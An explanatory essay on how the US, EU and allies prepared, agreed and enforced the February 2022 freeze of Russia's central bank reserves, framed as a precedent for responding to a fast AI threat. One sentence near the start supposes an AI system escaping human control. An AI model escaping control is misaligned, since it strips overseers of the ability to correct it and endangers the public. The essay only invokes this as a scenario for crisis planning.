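# The Western freeze of Russian central bank reserves in February 2022: how joint emergency action was prepared, agreed and enforced, and what it shows about responding to a fast AI threat

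## What central bank reserves are, and why Russia's could be frozen

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Two days later the leaders of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission (the EU's executive body) announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves abroad. They would also cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. By Monday 28 February the United States, the EU and Japan had barred the central bank from its accounts, and Russia had lost the use of roughly half of its more than $600 billion in reserves. If an AI system escaped human control, governments might also have only days, or hours, to act together, and the freeze is one of the few precedents they could study.

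### What reserves are for

A central bank's reserves are the foreign currency, bonds, deposits and gold that it holds to support its own currency and pay for imports. Under the accounting standard set by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), these assets must also be "readily available to and controlled by" the monetary authorities (*Frequently Asked Questions on the Characteristics of Reserve Assets*, 2011). Very little is held as banknotes. In June 2021, foreign government bonds made up 38% of Russia's reserves, deposits and account balances 24%, and gold 22%, according to the country's central bank, the Bank of Russia (2022). Most of the remainder was other bonds.

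Suppose a dollar costs 80 roubles, and a scare leads people in Moscow to try to buy a billion dollars in one day. If nobody will sell that many at 80, buyers bid 90 roubles and then 100, and Russia's imports become more expensive. The central bank can hold the price at 80 by selling a billion dollars from its reserves. It can create roubles but not dollars, so it can keep doing this only until its reserves run out. Large reserves can also calm people before the bank has to spend much of them.

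After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the rouble lost half its value against the dollar, and the central bank spent $130 billion to steady it, according to Gordon (2022), in *Banks are stopping Putin from tapping a $630 billion war chest*. On the day of the 2022 invasion, the dollar jumped to 90 roubles, and the central bank began selling foreign currency again. The dollar closed the next day at 84.25 roubles, as Aris (2022) reported in *West to sanction Russia's central bank*. Aris wrote that Russia's total reserves could pay for 17 months of imports, while economists usually treat three months as the minimum.

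### A claim on somebody else

The central bank in the example holds its billion dollars in an account at a foreign bank, not in a vault in Moscow. To deliver them to the buyers, it instructs the foreign bank to debit that account and credit the buyers' banks. The sale cannot go through if the foreign bank does nothing.

Holding reserves abroad therefore means having a claim on an institution in another country. For deposits, that institution is a foreign central bank or commercial bank. For bonds, it is usually a custodian, an institution that holds securities or cash for others, such as Euroclear in Brussels. The custodian records who owns which bond, and an owner who wants to sell sends it an instruction. All these institutions must obey the law of the place where they operate. When the government there forbids them to carry out the Russian central bank's instructions, Russia keeps its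 claims but cannot sell the bonds or withdraw the deposits.

In March 2022, the Bank of Russia acknowledged that foreign governments can freeze non-cash currency reserves, because these always sit in accounts at foreign banks. It said keeping the money at home would be like having no reserves at all, because a country needs reserves to pay foreigners in a crisis. Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia* quotes these answers from the bank's website.

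A freeze (EU officials often say "immobilisation") is a ban on transactions. The owner keeps legal title but can neither move the assets nor use them. Confiscation takes the title away. A government can lift a freeze and hand everything back, whereas confiscated money goes to somebody else. The coalition, meaning the G7 countries, the EU and the states that joined them, froze Russia's reserves and did not confiscate them. Interfax (2022) reported the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, saying in April 2022 that the reserves were "frozen" and not seized. Russia still counts the money as its own. Its published total of $809.3 billion for 1 March 2026 includes a large portion over which it has only limited control, according to Interfax's *Russia's int'l reserves fall 2.9% in Feb to $809.3 bln* (2026). Counting that portion is hard to reconcile with the IMF's test. Confiscation would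 also have been new. *Seizing central bank assets?* (Ferrari Minesso, Krahnke and colleagues, 2025), which compiled freezes and seizures from 1914 to 2024, found no case in which a country outside a war had seized central bank assets to pay for rebuilding a third country while the fighting went on.

SWIFT carries messages between banks, but no money. When a bank in Moscow pays a supplier's bank in Milan, it sends a standard message stating which accounts to debit and which to credit, and the banks then change their own books. SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. More than 2,400 financial institutions own it and more than 11,000, in 200 countries, use it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress. A bank that loses access keeps its money but has to find a clumsier way to tell its partners what to pay. OMFIF's *Reserves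 freeze sends shivers through Moscow*, a commentary from a think tank on central banking, pointed out that a Russian bank still on the network could also take a payment and then settle with an excluded bank inside Russia. This workaround does not help a central bank whose foreign banker is forbidden to pay out its balance.

### Fortress Russia

Russia had been preparing for financial sanctions since 2014, when Western governments imposed a first round over Crimea. Its reserves grew from $368 billion to about $630 billion in seven years, by Gordon's figures. Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022) put them at $643.2 billion on 18 February 2022, the last weekly figure before the war. At the end of 2021 only China, Japan, Switzerland and India had more, according to *Russia's foreign currency and gold reserves hit record high* (2022), a bulletin from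 BOFIT, a Bank of Finland institute. Much of the growth came from oil. Under a budget rule, the state saved the extra oil and gas income it earned when the oil price was above a set level, and the central bank bought foreign currency with it.

Commentators called the result "Fortress Russia", and Axios described the reserves as its keystone. In *Elvira Nabiullina's speech at joint meeting of State Duma dedicated committees* (Nabiullina, 2022), the central bank's governor listed several other defences for the lower house of parliament. Russian banks had cut the foreign-currency share of their assets from 35% in early 2016 to 19% at the start of 2022. Card payments inside the country no longer passed through processors abroad. After the first threats to disconnect Russia from SWIFT, in 2014, the central bank built an alternative messaging system, although only 52 foreign organisations had joined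 it by April 2022. Aris reports that from 2016 the government also wrote clauses into its new foreign bonds that let it repay in roubles if it could not pay in foreign currency.

In *The Economics of Sanctions*, the economists Itskhoki and Ribakova (2024) argue that light sanctions can signal that heavier ones will follow. They think the 2014 round probably helped persuade Russia not to advance further that year, when it was unready for heavier sanctions. But they note that the warning also gave Russia time to build up its economic defences before those sanctions arrived.

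### What the stockpile contained

The central bank published the make-up of its reserves at least six months late to avoid moving markets. When the coalition's officials planned the freeze, the latest public breakdown was for 30 June 2021. The figures for 1 January 2022 came out in April, after the freeze, in the Bank of Russia's *Годовой отчет Банка России за 2021 год* (2022), its annual report for 2021. The bank then stopped publishing regular breakdowns, citing sanctions risk. The totals in the breakdown are somewhat lower than the headline figure for reserves because the bank calculates the two differently.

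| Share by currency (%) | 30 June 2021 ($585.3bn) | 1 January 2022 ($612.9bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| Gold | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| US dollar | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| Chinese yuan | 13.1 | 17.1 |
| Pound sterling | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Japanese yen | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Canadian, Australian and Singapore dollars | 4.3 | 4.5 |

| Share by country (%) | 30 June 2021 | 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in Russia | 21.7 | 21.5 |
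| China | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| France | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Japan | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| United States | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| United Kingdom | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| Austria | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Canada | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| International institutions | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Other countries | 10.7 | 5.8 |

In the second table, "country" means the home of whoever issued the bond or took the deposit, so a French bond held by a custodian in Brussels counts under France. Belgium, where Euroclear keeps its books, has no separate line. The data therefore gave the coalition a fair idea of how much it could freeze, but were a poor guide to where those assets were held.

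The Congressional Research Service estimated from the June 2021 figures that the freeze might cover about half of Russia's reserves, and warned that Russia could have moved money since then. The January 2022 figures give little sign that it had. The seven coalition countries in the table accounted for 48.6% of the reserves in June and 51.6% in January, and Germany's share rose by six percentage points.

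### Why leaving the dollar helped so little

Two parts of the stockpile were safe. The first was 2,248 tonnes of gold. OMFIF's commentary counted some gold among the assets held in custody abroad, but the Bank of Russia maintains that all of it is in the bank's own vaults on Russian territory, where no foreign institution can block access to it. Selling the gold would be harder. In March 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which issues and enforces US sanctions, said its existing measures covered transactions in Russia's reserve gold. OMFIF thought that probably only China's central bank or a few sovereign funds would risk such a trade.

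The yuan assets were safe because China made a political choice not to block them. They too were claims on foreign institutions, and China could have blocked them just as Germany blocked euros. Within a week of the invasion, China's banking regulator announced that it would not take part in the sanctions.

How much of the rest could be frozen depended on which countries took part. Between the end of 2013 and the end of 2021, the central bank cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 41.6% to 10.9%. That would have been a good defence against the United States acting alone. At the start of 2022, dollar assets came to about $67 billion, and claims on American issuers and banks to only about $39 billion. But Russia had moved much of the money into the currencies of America's allies. During 2021 alone, the dollar's share fell by 10.3 percentage points while the euro's rose by 4.7 and the yuan's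 by 4.3, according to figures in Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*. By January 2022, the bank held some $208 billion in euros, $38 billion in sterling and $36 billion in yen. Together with the dollar assets, these came to about $349 billion, which was 57% of the reserves and about five times the dollar holdings alone.

Ivan Tkachev, economics editor at the Russian news outlet RBK, told Aris that Moscow kept so much in euros because the government had expected American sanctions on its dollars but "genuinely believed the EU wouldn't join". Nabiullina said Russia needed both currencies. Dollars and euros paid for two thirds of its imports and 85% of its exports, and Russian companies, banks and the state owed their foreign debts in them. The central bank therefore held dollars and euros for a financial crisis and gold and yuan for a geopolitical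 one, which the Bank of Russia (2022) called two safety cushions.

Her account explains why Russia kept hard currency at all, but not why it swapped dollars for euros. The swap lowered the danger only if the United States might act without the EU. The euros did not earn more either: in the year to June 2021, the central bank lost 0.54% on its euro portfolio, measured in euros, and earned 0.12% on its dollars. Tkachev's reading fits the numbers better.

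The second cushion, gold and yuan, had grown from 8.3% of the reserves to 38.6%, or about $237 billion. Without that shift, a joint freeze could have reached nearly all of them. But Russians who rushed to sell roubles that February wanted dollars and euros, and Nabiullina told the Duma's committees that gold and yuan did not let the bank respond promptly in the domestic market. The coalition's freeze had set off a run on the rouble and also blocked the dollar and euro reserves meant for countering one.

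## Preparing before the invasion, November 2021 to February 2022

The coalition had about four months to prepare because American intelligence agencies saw the invasion coming. A first alarm had come in April 2021, when Russia massed about 100,000 troops on Ukraine's border but did not attack. *The secret planning that kept the White House a step ahead*, a Washington Post column excerpted by HotAir, reports that US Secretary of State Antony Blinken and other officials discussed the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a NATO meeting in Brussels that month and urged them to prepare. That summer, President Joe Biden spared a company building Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, from a first round of sanctions. The decision was controversial, but the columnist thought it was probably crucial to winning German support later.

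The New York Times' *Wooing Allies, Publicizing Putin's Plans* (2022) reported that Biden's national security team presented evidence of a new Russian military build-up in a series of top-secret meetings in October 2021. At the G20 summit at the end of that month, the Americans gave Britain, France and Germany a detailed account of it. Many European officials doubted that the threat was so serious. On 7 December, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) that the administration still did not believe Putin had decided to invade. For much of the winter, officials negotiated penalties for an invasion that might never happen.

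### Who prepared what in Washington

Shortly before Thanksgiving (25 November), Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen met intelligence, defence and diplomatic officials in the White House Situation Room, where they concluded that Russia might be preparing to invade. Yellen said she would urge her counterparts abroad to start preparing an economic response, and she began making calls after the holiday, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How the U.S. and EU Cut Russia Off From the Global Economy* (2022). Biden asked her to draw up the possible measures, according to the Financial Times' *The New Era of Financial Warfare* (2022). CNN's Phil Mattingly wrote in *Inside the months of work that allowed the US and its allies* (2022) that a group of other officials had begun work on sanctions in October, and that by mid-November the National Security Council (NSC), the Treasury, and the State and Commerce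 Departments were lobbying allies.

Daleep Singh and Wally Adeyemo led the sanctions planning. Singh, a former official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was Biden's deputy national security adviser for international economics and the White House's main contact for the Europeans. Adeyemo, the deputy Treasury secretary, oversaw the Treasury's sanctions work from day to day. The Commerce Department handled export controls, which restrict the goods and technologies companies may sell abroad.

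A separate group, which officials called the Tiger Team, planned for the invasion as a whole. In November Sullivan asked Alexander Bick, the NSC's director for strategic planning, to lead it. Bick brought in the Treasury, the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Homeland Security, and the US aid agency. Intelligence officers worked through what Russia might do, from seizing part of Ukraine to replacing its government. An NSC official said in HotAir's *Inside the White House preparations for a Russian invasion* (2022), an extract from a Washington Post report, that planners pick several plausible scenarios and prepare for each, so they do not need to predict the right one.

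The team tested its plans in two tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. Each lasted several hours, and Cabinet officials took part in one. The result was a playbook of possible responses from the first day of an invasion to the end of the second week, according to the same Post report, quoted in Political Wire's *White House Prepares Possible Response to Russia* (2022). Bick later called it a "break glass" playbook, according to *Alexander Bick*, his profile page at the University of Virginia's Miller Center. Officials said the exercises had prompted them to take some steps before any invasion.

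The Treasury also had to know what the sanctions might do to Western markets. On 28 February a senior official told reporters that Yellen and the official had been meeting financial regulators since the end of 2021 to tell them which actions Biden was considering and ask about possible side effects, and that their own team had worked through scenarios (White House, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials*, 2022). The official was answering a question about whether the freeze might disrupt dollar funding markets, but did not say whether the regulators had looked at the freeze itself.

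### What the dispute of 2014 had taught

Singh and Adeyemo had both worked in the Obama administration when Russia annexed Crimea, and officials told Mattingly that the experience served as a guide. In March 2014 Barack Obama and European leaders publicly threatened heavy economic sanctions, but for the next four months they penalised little more than a circle of people close to Putin.

In *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Edward Fishman, a former State Department official who wrote *Chokepoints*, a history of recent American sanctions, gave two reasons for the delay. Leaders lacked the will to act, and they spent months negotiating because they did not know which sanctions their own economies could tolerate. On 16 July 2014 the United States lost patience and restricted several big Russian banks and energy companies without the EU. American bank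 executives were furious, because they expected clients to take their business to Frankfurt and London. The next day Russia's proxies in eastern Ukraine shot down an airliner, flight MH17, and killed almost 300 people, most of them Dutch. The Europeans then imposed stronger sanctions than the Americans had.

Biden's officials tried to settle early how much economic pain each ally could accept, and they refused to act without the Europeans. In January 2022 senators from both parties were drafting a bill to impose sanctions before any invasion. The White House feared that such a unilateral step would split the coalition and give Putin a pretext to attack. The bill failed because the parties disagreed over its timing and scale.

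### One office in Brussels

The EU's more recent sanctions on Belarus had ended up much weaker than intended because member states sought exemptions for their own industries. To avoid a repeat, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had her office run the preparations through her chief of staff, Björn Seibert, a former German defence official. An EU diplomat told the Financial Times that Seibert was the only person on the European side who had a full overview.

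Seibert met national representatives four or five at a time to reduce the risk of leaks, and called these meetings "confessionals". In them, Seibert tried to find out which exports each country could give up and where it would run into legal or political trouble. A government with objections had to raise them in a small group, months before a summit where it could have held up the whole package.

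Seibert and Singh began talking about sanctions in December. A senior State Department official told the Financial Times that top American officials spent an average of 10 to 15 hours a week on secure calls and video conferences with the EU and its member states. Over the 13 weeks between Thanksgiving and the invasion, that comes to 130 to 195 hours.

In early February a small American delegation travelled to Britain, France, Belgium and Germany to work out the remaining details. The meetings often ran for six hours, the Associated Press reported (Boak 2022, *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*). When the talks stalled, the negotiators put Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the phone. She recalled telling her counterparts that they could refuse now, but would not want to be holdouts once the body bags started coming out of Ukraine.

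### The package that was ready

Export controls took up much of this effort. The United States relied on its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims the right to block sales of foreign goods made with American equipment, software or blueprints. It had applied the rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and now planned to apply it to all of Russia. The goods included semiconductors, lasers, sensors and aircraft parts. At least 80% of Russia's commercial aircraft came from Boeing or Airbus, so a ban on parts could eventually ground most of them.

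The burden fell mainly on Europe, because the EU sold Russia about $100 billion of goods a year, while direct American exports came to less than $10 billion. Every EU member had to take part, because otherwise a Russian company could have imported banned products through a member state that did not control them. EU specialists needed three days just to match American export codes with European ones. The two sides agreed that Washington would police American companies, while the Commission and the member states would police European ones. According to Boak, all the allies had signed on before the invasion.

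The other half of what officials called the "Day Zero" package dealt with banks. The United States would cut Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, off from international markets and freeze the American assets of VTB, the second largest. The package did not restrict oil and gas. Europe bought nearly half of its gas and a quarter of its crude oil from Russia, and Biden repeatedly brought up the risk of higher prices at home, where inflation was at a 40-year high. The package also left Russian banks connected to SWIFT, since several European governments did not want to cut them off.

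On 24 February EU leaders quickly approved their share of the Day Zero package. By Fishman's account, the package looked much too weak within a day because European opinion had shifted so far. It had not included the freeze that the coalition announced on 26 February.

### Was the freeze planned?

The people involved have given conflicting accounts of how much they planned the freeze before the invasion. On the White House call of 28 February, one official said the freeze was the result of months of planning "across our respective governments". Another said the administration had been "talking about taking this action for months", and had considered when and how to use it and which countries would have to join. An official who had worked on the 2014 sanctions said the Treasury had known about Russia's war chest and had expected to need to target it at some point.

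Three weeks later, two senior officials gave Boak a different account. They said the administration had at first kept the option from the allies, for fear that Russia would move its money, and raised it with them only once the invasion had begun. The Japan Times likewise reported that Sullivan's team closely guarded its plan for the freeze so that Russian intelligence would not find out.

The Financial Times reported that pre-war planning focused more on which banks to remove from SWIFT than on the freeze, which came out of 72 hours of intense diplomacy. According to the Wall Street Journal, Singh and Seibert had concentrated on state-owned banks and export controls. In *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025), an essay adapted from *Chokepoints*, Fishman writes that the option was so extreme that it "had never received thorough vetting on either side ...".

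Most of this evidence is consistent if a few people in Washington had the idea early but never turned it into an agreed plan. Fishman's essay supports that reading. Biden had warned of the most severe sanctions ever imposed, and Singh thought this could only mean freezing the reserves. Singh and a few colleagues could have discussed the freeze for months while the formal talks with Europe dealt with banks and computer chips.

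The events of that weekend suggest that the discussion had not been very thorough. Yellen, whom Biden had asked to design the sanctions, was still reviewing the details of the freeze on Saturday 26 February. She worried that other countries would stop holding their reserves in dollars, and Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, had to persuade her by phone. That was the most obvious objection to the measure, and a proper review in the autumn would have dealt with it. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had only a few hours to weigh it. The British Treasury spent the weekend rushing to finish the details before markets opened.

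Two of the statements cannot be right as they stand. An official said on 28 February that the allied governments had spent months planning the freeze together, which cannot be true if the allies first heard of it after the invasion. The official was probably referring to the sanctions talks in general. Fishman said on ChinaTalk that the measure was "too politically radical to even consider" before the war, which is hard to reconcile with Singh's reading of Biden's threat. It would be more accurate to say that nobody expected the leaders to approve it.

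The accounts also differ on why the allies did not hear of it. Boak's sources gave secrecy as the reason. Fishman's version suggests the reasons were political, since the Americans had not reached a consensus among themselves and the Europeans were resisting milder steps. As late as the day of the invasion, Biden said publicly that the rest of Europe did not want to cut Russia off from SWIFT. An official who expected a refusal had little reason to propose something harsher. Boak's sources spoke anonymously in March 2022, when the freeze looked like a success, and deliberate concealment was the more flattering explanation. The fear of leaks was real, since Seibert was also guarding against them. But it cannot explain why Yellen had not made up her mind, so reluctance probably mattered at least as much.

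The idea was public knowledge, since the United States had already sanctioned the central banks of Iran, Venezuela and North Korea. Within hours of the invasion, Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, sent Washington her own written proposal for punishing Russia's central bank. Moscow did not know whether the coalition would be willing to do it.

### Secrecy or preparation

Officials had good reason to hide that willingness. Soon after the EU summit on the night of 24 February, European officials learned that Russia's central bank had asked commercial custodians about moving assets out of the West. Over the weekend it tried to move them, and the Americans expected it to try to move far more when business resumed on Monday. Russia had only a few days' notice, but it might have had ten weeks to move its reserves if the coalition had debated a freeze among dozens of governments in December.

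The Wall Street Journal's *The West's Economic War Plan Against Russia* quotes Fishman as saying that the Kremlin probably thought its central bank "too big to sanction", and that Putin might otherwise have dealt with the exposure sooner. Even then, Russia could not have protected all its reserves. Adeyemo told the Financial Times that it had no other convertible currency to use. It could have bought more gold and yuan, but Nabiullina later said that these were of little use for defending the rouble quickly. If warned, Russia would have had more money out of the coalition's reach but fewer of the dollars and euros it needed in a panic.

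The most serious harm from secrecy may have been that it weakened deterrence. A threat can only deter someone who knows about it, and Fishman argues that the coalition left Putin to guess what "the most severe sanctions" meant. The coalition had never agreed how far it would go, and Putin took the vagueness for weakness. Fishman thinks the leaders would have had a much better chance of preventing the war if they had committed in advance to the measures they eventually took.

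The Americans did try to be overheard discussing the rest of the package. In the ChinaTalk interview, Fishman agreed with the host that officials had sometimes discussed sanctions on ordinary phones so that Russian intelligence would hear that the preparations were real. This is consistent with the Financial Times report of long hours on secure lines, since officials could have protected the details while letting Moscow know that the work was going on. Such a signal was riskier with the reserves, because any threat clear enough to frighten Putin would also have given the central bank reason to start moving its money.

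Whether a clear threat would have worked is uncertain. Critics in Congress wanted more than a threat. In an oral history quoted on a Tufts University website, Senator Lindsey Graham said that severe sanctions before the invasion, together with weapons for Ukraine, could have changed Russia's calculations. Matthew Miller, who worked for the administration, replied that he remembered nobody who had seen any strategic value in imposing sanctions early. His answer does not settle Fishman's point, because a government can announce exactly which sanctions it will impose before imposing them. But Fishman also said on ChinaTalk that Putin had watched the West respond mildly for seven or eight years after Crimea, and that better preparation might not have changed Putin's mind. By February, many in the White House no longer expected sanctions to stop Putin.

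If the officials were right, keeping quiet about the reserves did little harm and kept roughly $300 billion within reach. But if the prospect of losing that money would have made Putin back down, their silence was a terrible mistake. Nobody outside the Kremlin knows which is true. Given what the officials knew by February, hiding their intentions from Russia was reasonable.

Their limited private preparation is harder to defend. Yellen's staff could have studied the risk to the dollar without telling any ally, and Singh could have sounded out one or two trusted counterparts, as Seibert did in the confessionals. Each extra person would have added some risk of a leak. But the coalition would have had a draft that finance ministries had already checked, and Yellen would have raised her objection in December instead of on the last afternoon.

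The planners remembered from 2014 how long it takes to agree on sanctions, but they seem to have given less thought to how quickly European governments moved after MH17 was shot down that year, when they accepted within days what they had resisted for months. The Tiger Team had scenarios for a small invasion and a large one, but the sanctions planners had no agreed package in case a large one made their allies willing to go much further. Fishman told ChinaTalk that harsher plans, made in advance, would have hurt Russia's economy sooner and helped Ukraine on the battlefield.

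The preparation had mostly not covered a reserve freeze, but it still helped. By 24 February the officials who had to agree on the freeze had been talking to each other for three months, and they knew who could speak for each government. Officials on the 28 February call credited the trust built in those talks for the speed of the decision. They had an interest in saying so, but Singh's European counterparts had assured him the weekend before the call that their governments would follow if Washington went first.

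The freeze was also much simpler than the export controls. It had a single target, few institutions held the assets, and the main legal powers already existed. Nobody had to compile a list of products or compare customs codes. The coalition could improvise a ban on dealing with one central bank over a weekend, whereas matching the export codes alone had taken three days.

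## Agreeing on the measure in three days, 24 to 26 February 2022

Germany began to change course two days before the full-scale invasion. On 21 February Putin recognised two separatist territories in eastern Ukraine as independent. Shortly before noon the next day, Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted Nord Stream 2, an $11 billion gas pipeline that had long divided his party. A State Department official told the Financial Times that this was a crucial signal to hesitant Europeans "that sacred cows would have to be sacrificed". Germany's foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, already wanted to target Russia's central bank and exclude some banks from SWIFT, but Scholz was still resisting, according to The New York Times' *How the West Marshaled a Stunning Show of Unity Against Russia* (2022).

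Also on 22 February, Ukraine's culture minister, Oleksandr Tkachenko, urged Chrystia Freeland, Canada's finance minister, to get the reserves frozen before Russia could move them. Freeland began calling American counterparts that day, a Canadian government source told Scherer and Nickel of Reuters. On 23 February Yellen thanked Freeland by phone for Canada's help in developing sanctions, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Call with Canada* (2022). American officials later said they had kept the idea of a freeze from their allies until the invasion, but if the Canadian source is right, Canada was already pressing them for one.

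### Thursday 24 February

A few hours after Russian tanks crossed the border, Freeland sent the US Treasury and the State Department a paper outlining a possible measure against the central bank. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, raised the idea the same day at an emergency video meeting of the G7 leaders.

That evening the leaders of the 27 EU member states met in Brussels, without advisers or electronic devices. Charles Michel, who chaired the summit, had called it before knowing when Russia would attack. Scholz and a few others were reluctant to adopt some of the harshest proposals, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Zelensky Appeal Led to Historic Sanctions* (Goddard, 2022). Then Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, joined by video from Kyiv and asked for tougher sanctions and more weapons. "This might be the last time you see me alive," he told them, according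 to two sources cited by Axios and relayed by Lichtenberg (2022).

Officials called the speech a "game changer", but it did not produce an agreement that night. *Outcome of the special European Council meeting of 24 February 2022*, a European Parliament briefing (Anghel, 2022), recorded that the leaders found no consensus on SWIFT or gas. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, described SWIFT after the summit as still open for negotiation. The New York Times reported that leaders told their envoys that night and the next morning to go ahead with removing many Russian banks from SWIFT. These accounts are compatible if the summit ended without a deal and governments changed their instructions over the following hours.

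At the same summit, Italy's prime minister, Mario Draghi, argued for sanctions on the central bank, although Italy bought a great deal of Russian gas and had often been hesitant about sanctions. An EU official told the Financial Times that Draghi argued Russia could use its reserves to soften the effect of the other measures, so the coalition had to freeze the reserves.

The central bank could use its reserves to support the rouble, pay for imports and lend dollars to Russian banks that sanctions had stopped from borrowing abroad. An Atlantic Council analyst had estimated that the reserves could fill the gap for "several years" even if Europe stopped buying Russian energy altogether, according to a New Yorker article by Benjamin Wallace-Wells reproduced in *How Economic Sanctions On Russia Were Designed To Be the Most Severe* (Low, 2022). On this reasoning, each financial sanction would use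 up some of Russia's reserves but do little harm to its economy until the reserves ran out.

The argument is weaker for export controls, because Russia could not use its reserves to buy microchips that suppliers refused to sell, although it could pay smugglers a higher price for them. But most of the other measures the coalition had imposed by Thursday night were financial, and Russia's central bank was already selling foreign currency to support the rouble.

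### Friday 25 February

Protests against the invasion spread through European cities, and Fishman puts the crowds in the hundreds of thousands. Many protesters demanded that the West cut Russian banks off from SWIFT. At an emergency NATO video summit, Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, made the same demand, and the leaders of Poland, Latvia and the Czech Republic backed him.

Before the summit, Biden and von der Leyen had agreed by phone that their teams would work on further sanctions. Singh and Seibert, who had run the pre-war talks for the White House and the Commission, started talking "the moment Daleep [Singh] was awake", an EU official told Wallace-Wells. They thought the leaders would now accept a SWIFT cut-off, and saw a chance to propose a harsher measure that fewer people were discussing. Singh suggested barring the Russian central bank's counterparts from dealing with it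 at all.

A senior American official told Wallace-Wells that the White House "almost had to wait until there was an emotional valence". In *Hollow Myths and Harsh Realities*, a speech at the Brookings Institution, Singh (2024) used the same unusual phrase about Zelensky's address. He said that even as Russian tanks entered Ukraine, it was "no sure thing" that the partners would agree to severe sanctions.

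They also had a deadline, because Russia was already asking custodians about moving its assets. An EU official told the Financial Times that the measures had to be ready before markets opened on Monday, so that banks would not process Russia's orders. Freeland was pressing for the same deadline.

### What the leaders could choose from

The coalition had little room left for more sanctions on individual banks, the easiest step because officials had spent months preparing them. By Saturday, American measures alone covered Russia's ten largest financial institutions, which held nearly 80% of the banking sector's assets. A. Wess Mitchell, who had been responsible for Europe at the State Department under Donald Trump, called the opening package "astonishingly weak" and said markets had already priced in something like it. Further rounds would have hit smaller banks, and the central bank could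 still have helped them.

Removing Russian banks from SWIFT had the most public support. It would affect a bank's dealings with the whole world, including countries outside the coalition. A White House (2022) briefing on 26 February described an excluded bank having to arrange its payments by telephone or fax. But European companies paid for Russian gas through the same network, and Germany and Italy feared that those payments would be disrupted. Some American officials worried that a cut-off would push Russia closer to China financially.

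Oil and gas were Russia's largest source of income and supplied about 40% of the federal budget, but the coalition did not sanction them at first. Singh (2023) explained why in *Statement by Daleep Singh*, his testimony to a Senate committee. The planners looked for things that Russia needed from the coalition and could not easily replace, but in energy each side depended on the other. An embargo could also have increased Russia's income, because if Russia sold 10% less oil and the shortage raised the price by 20%, it would earn 8% more. In the 2024 speech, Singh gave this risk of a net gain for Putin as a reason for later capping the price of Russian oil instead of relying only on import bans.

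The reserve freeze fitted Singh's test much better. Russia could not replace dollars, euros, pounds and yen with another currency it could use as freely, and a freeze did not stop Europeans from buying gas. A freeze would also make the bank sanctions already in force more painful, as Draghi had argued. But nobody had frozen the reserves of such a large economy, let alone one belonging to a nuclear power, and Nicholas Mulder, a historian of sanctions at Cornell University, doubted that anyone could predict the consequences. The freeze would also achieve little unless most of the countries holding the reserves took part. As long as Europe kept buying oil and gas, Russia would go on earning foreign currency to replace what it had lost.

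OMFIF argued that Europe's reluctance to cut all Russian banks off from SWIFT led to a stronger measure, the freeze, being used instead. That reluctance probably explains part of the freeze's appeal, because the freeze let Europe punish Russia severely without interrupting energy payments. But Draghi's argument did not depend on what happened to SWIFT, and by Wallace-Wells's account Singh and Seibert turned their attention to the central bank when a SWIFT deal was starting to look possible, so they were adding to that deal rather than looking for a substitute.

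### Saturday 26 February

According to the Guardian, Zelensky called more than a dozen leaders on Saturday, including Macron, von der Leyen, Draghi, Scholz and Johnson, as well as the Pope. He asked for arms and tougher sanctions, and by the evening Germany had accepted the removal of some banks from SWIFT. The Guardian noted that the freeze did not come directly from this lobbying. A European official said that governments had kept the freeze "in our back pocket".

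Von der Leyen was also making calls all day, from the 13th floor of the Commission's headquarters in Brussels, to get the Western governments to agree. The Japan Times reported that in Washington, tired officials crowded into Jake Sullivan's office in the morning and waited for Biden to join them on a secure line. A deal was close, but Yellen was still going through the details of the freeze, and the Europeans feared the Russians would find out about it first. "We were all waiting around, asking, 'What's taking so long?'" an EU official told the Financial Times.

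In Fishman's account, Yellen worried most about the dollar. Foreign central banks hold much of their savings in US government bonds because they expect to be able to sell them in an emergency. A freeze would show them that Washington could stop them from selling just when they needed the money. If they then bought fewer American bonds, the United States would have to pay more to borrow and would find it harder to run large deficits. The damage might take years to appear and would fall on America even if the sanctions worked. The Wall Street Journal's *Unprecedented coordination from late November set the stage for aggressive sanctions* attributed the same fear to American officials generally.

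*Punishing Putin*, a book by the Bloomberg journalist Stephanie Baker, describes a different concern. According to a review of the book in The American Conservative, *The U.S. Hurt Itself With Russia Sanctions*, Yellen at first refused to agree because of what the freeze might do to currency markets. That danger would have been greatest in the first days, when banks and traders had to work out which transactions were still legal. The two accounts do not conflict, since a Treasury secretary would have had to consider both dangers.

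Von der Leyen asked Draghi to settle the matter with Yellen directly. Draghi and Yellen had dealt with financial crises together when he ran the European Central Bank and she chaired the US Federal Reserve, and the Irish Times' *Draghi a quietly crucial player in imposing sanctions on Russia* traces their good relationship to that time. One of Baker's sources said they "spoke the same language, and I'm not talking about English". Yellen relented after the call, and the United States agreed within hours.

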